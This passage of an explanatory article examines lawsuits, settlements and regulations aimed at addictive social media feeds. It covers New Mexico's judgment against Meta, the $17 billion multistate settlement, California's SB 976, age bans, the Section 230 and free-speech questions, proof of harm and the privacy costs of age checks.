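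Thousands of such claims are pending. Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok tried to block them under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people post. On 10 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected their appeal. CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* reports that the lawsuits can go ahead. The plaintiffs still have to prove their cases.

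The next Los Angeles trial would have tested whether a second jury agreed with the first. The plaintiffs were an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi and a 16-year-old girl. Meta settled with the woman on confidential terms during jury selection (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026). Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Alphabet and TikTok had also settled (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

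Private settlements compensate individuals but do little to stop the race for user attention. Rivals and regulators don't learn which design caused the harm, and a company that pays to end a case may not have to change its feed. It would change the feed to avoid future claims only if it expected them to cost more than it earned from the extra viewing time.

### New Mexico and the $17 billion settlement

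New Mexico sued Meta as a state, so it didn't have to prove what had made any one person ill. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. He found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people on its apps for longer, and that these features had contributed to depression, anxiety and eating disorders among young people.

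The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $33 million for prevention and awareness. Meta said it would appeal.

The state had also asked for changes to Meta's recommender system, and Biedscheid named recommendations as one of the features that caused harm. He refused to order the changes, however, because doing so might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Instead, he required better methods of estimating users' ages, including an attempt within two years to build a model that can better identify children under 13. Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, praised the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still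 limit what his office can do to protect children.

Other states got more changes to the apps by negotiating. On 26 August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. It also accepted a "hard cap" on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, along with enforced pauses (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It will stop sending children push notifications during weekday school hours, limit features such as like counts, and check users' ages more thoroughly. The judge has approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

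The payment is about 8.5% of Meta's revenue for 2025, but the cap may matter more. A hard cap stops teenagers, whereas they could dismiss TikTok's prompt. But it binds only Meta, so a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok or YouTube. When the states first sued in 2023, Meta said it would have preferred to work with other companies on standards for "the many apps teens use". Meta would naturally want its competitors to face the same limits, but its argument could still be right.

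TikTok reached its own settlement with Alabama. EU officials told journalists that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their November findings.

### California's SB 976 and the age bans

California has passed the kind of general rule that the race argument supports, though it protects only minors. SB 976, enacted in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines such a feed mainly by its use of data about the user to choose or order posts, regardless of how gripping the feed is. A minor can still search for videos and see posts from accounts they follow.

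Without personalised recommendations, Instagram would still have friends' posts and Stories, but TikTok would lose its main feed, which provides most of what people use the app for.

The same law sets a one-hour default that only a verified parent can change. Until January 2027, its main restrictions apply only if a company actually knows a user's age. From then on, platforms must take reasonable steps to find out which users are minors. NetChoice, an industry group, challenged the law, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of it in place but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts by default. TikTok has since brought its own challenge and lost at an early stage.

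Other governments have gone further and restricted accounts by age. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. Smalley lists Spain, France, China, Turkey and the UK among the countries that have introduced similar bans or said they plan to.

No good measurement of how Australia's ban has affected children's attention, sleep or mental health seems to exist yet. The number of accounts platforms have closed would be a poor substitute, because a child can lie about their age or watch some videos without an account. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over 16, but this would miss part of the effect if older teenagers also use the apps less once their younger friends have left.

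A ban could help with the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among college students, since it would make other children leave at the same time. It would be a less complete solution than the campus shutdown the students imagined, because a 15-year-old whose classmates had mostly turned 16 would lose access while they kept it.

### Whether design can be separated from speech

The plaintiffs argue that they are suing over the design of a product, not anyone's videos. Critics reply that the two can't be separated. They argue that infinite scroll causes harm only when there is something to watch, since nobody would keep scrolling through videos of drying paint. If courts make companies pay for showing content in too compelling a way, the companies might also remove lawful material that some people need, such as videos about recovering from an eating disorder. This objection also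 comes from outside the industry. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns readers to consider what they are cheering for.

The objection that design cannot be separated from content applies to some features much more than to others. A notification at 11 a.m. interrupts a lesson whatever it contains, and a daily cap applies equally to cooking videos and political ones. Ranking is harder to separate from content because its purpose is to choose what people see. The EU's case about rabbit holes depends on the subject of the videos, since no one is investigating long runs of videos on harmless subjects such as baking.

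In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to display under its own content rules as expression protected by the First Amendment. It did not decide how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform whose software only predicts which videos people will finish therefore has a weaker claim to be expressing anything than one whose editors choose the videos.

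The companies' free-speech defence can also weaken their Section 230 defence. If the order of a feed is the company's own speech, a court may decide that Section 230 doesn't cover it, because that law concerns only other people's content. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned this way in a 2024 case against TikTok.

### Proving harm to one person

Heavy users of short video tend to have somewhat worse attention and mental health, but that association can't show why a particular person became ill. Suppose 10% of teenagers would become depressed without heavy use of these apps, and 13% do with it. Among 1,000 heavy users, 130 are depressed, and the apps caused 30 of those cases. For any one of the 130, the chance that the apps caused the depression is 30/130, or 23%. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, so all 130 would lose if they relied on these figures alone,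 including the 30 whom the apps had harmed.

Evidence about an individual plaintiff can change that estimate. She might have fallen ill soon after her use rose sharply and recovered when she stopped, or have been watching material related to her illness. The apps may also have worsened a condition that they did not start. The calculation leaves out this possibility, but a "substantial factor" test allows for it.

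A state can avoid much of the difficulty of proving which patients the apps harmed by suing over the whole population. If the rate of illness among 1,000 people rises from 10% to 13%, the state can claim the cost of treating the 30 extra cases without knowing which patients they are, but it still has to show that the apps caused the increase. Most studies of short video can't show that. The EU's Digital Services Act requires less proof of past harm, because the European Commission only has to show that TikTok didn't adequately assess or reduce a risk. The Commission can therefore act before the science is settled, but a confirmed breach wouldn't prove that the feed had made anyone ill.

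### Age checks and privacy

To treat minors differently, a platform has to identify them, which means checking adults too. If a platform has 90 million adult users and its software wrongly classes 5% of them as children, 4.5 million adults must prove their age or accept a child's version of the app. If they prove it with an identity document, someone has to handle that document securely, and people may become reluctant to look at anything they wouldn't want linked to their name.

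Platforms can reduce the loss of privacy from age checks by using an outside service that confirms only that a person is old enough. They can also estimate age from behaviour, as the New Mexico judge wants Meta to try. This avoids collecting documents, but platforms must analyse the behaviour of all users, including children, more closely.

Rules that apply to all ages don't require age checks. The EU's findings on infinite scroll and rabbit holes concern adults as well as children, so TikTok could respond by changing the feed for everyone. The objection would then be paternalism, because adults who enjoy the current feed would lose it too. Letting adults switch the old features back on would partly answer this. Far more people would probably keep the changed feed than would have chosen it, as happened when Meta hid like counts by default.

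### Where the minutes go

People often replace one app with another, as Indians did after their government banned TikTok and students did in the Chicago challenge. A limit on Instagram alone, or a ban on only the best-known platforms, could therefore leave teenagers watching nearly as much short video as before.

A rule can apply to every platform in one region without applying worldwide. Stokel-Walker quotes the internet researcher Tama Leaver, who expects TikTok's American version to keep diverging from the one used elsewhere. If Europeans had gentler versions of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, this separation would make European rules more effective, because users couldn't easily switch to the American versions. It would also leave users elsewhere with the old feeds.

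### What each measure changes

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Who it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU findings, February 2026 | Interface | TikTok | Preliminary |
| EU findings, November 2026 | Ranking | TikTok | Preliminary |
| KIDS Act | Ranking, hours and age | Platforms in the EU | Proposed |
| SB 976 | Ranking and hours for minors | Platforms in California | In force, with age checks from 2027 |
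| States' settlement | Hours and interface for minors | Meta | Approved for the 29 states in the federal case |
| New Mexico order | Age checks and money for treatment | Meta | Meta plans to appeal |
| Los Angeles verdict | Damages for one person | Meta and YouTube | On appeal |
| Australia's ban | Age | Major platforms | In force |

An interface rule is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can open the app and check whether it still scrolls endlessly. It also fits the experiments on attention, in which rapid switching between clips seemed to do more harm than their content. But a platform can follow such a rule and still choose clips for how well they hold attention, and users who have to tap for each new video may keep watching anyway.

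Changing the ranking addresses the choice of clips more directly, but it is the hardest change to check. The Commission needed two and a half years to develop its tests, and a company could technically comply by replacing viewing time with another measure that predicts it. The most useful rule might specify a result, such as how many weight-loss videos a feed may show in a row to someone who has been watching them, and let the company choose the formula.

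Limits on hours don't require anyone to judge how an app ranks videos, but they can fail if each app counts only its own minutes. A child with four apps and a one-hour cap on each could still watch for four hours. A limit on the total would avoid this, and Ichihashi and Kim's model suggests it could also improve the apps. In their example with two apps, halving a user's available time cuts each app's addictiveness by about two-thirds and roughly doubles the user's net benefit. With less time to fill, the user loses little by dropping one app, so each has to be less addictive to avoid being dropped.
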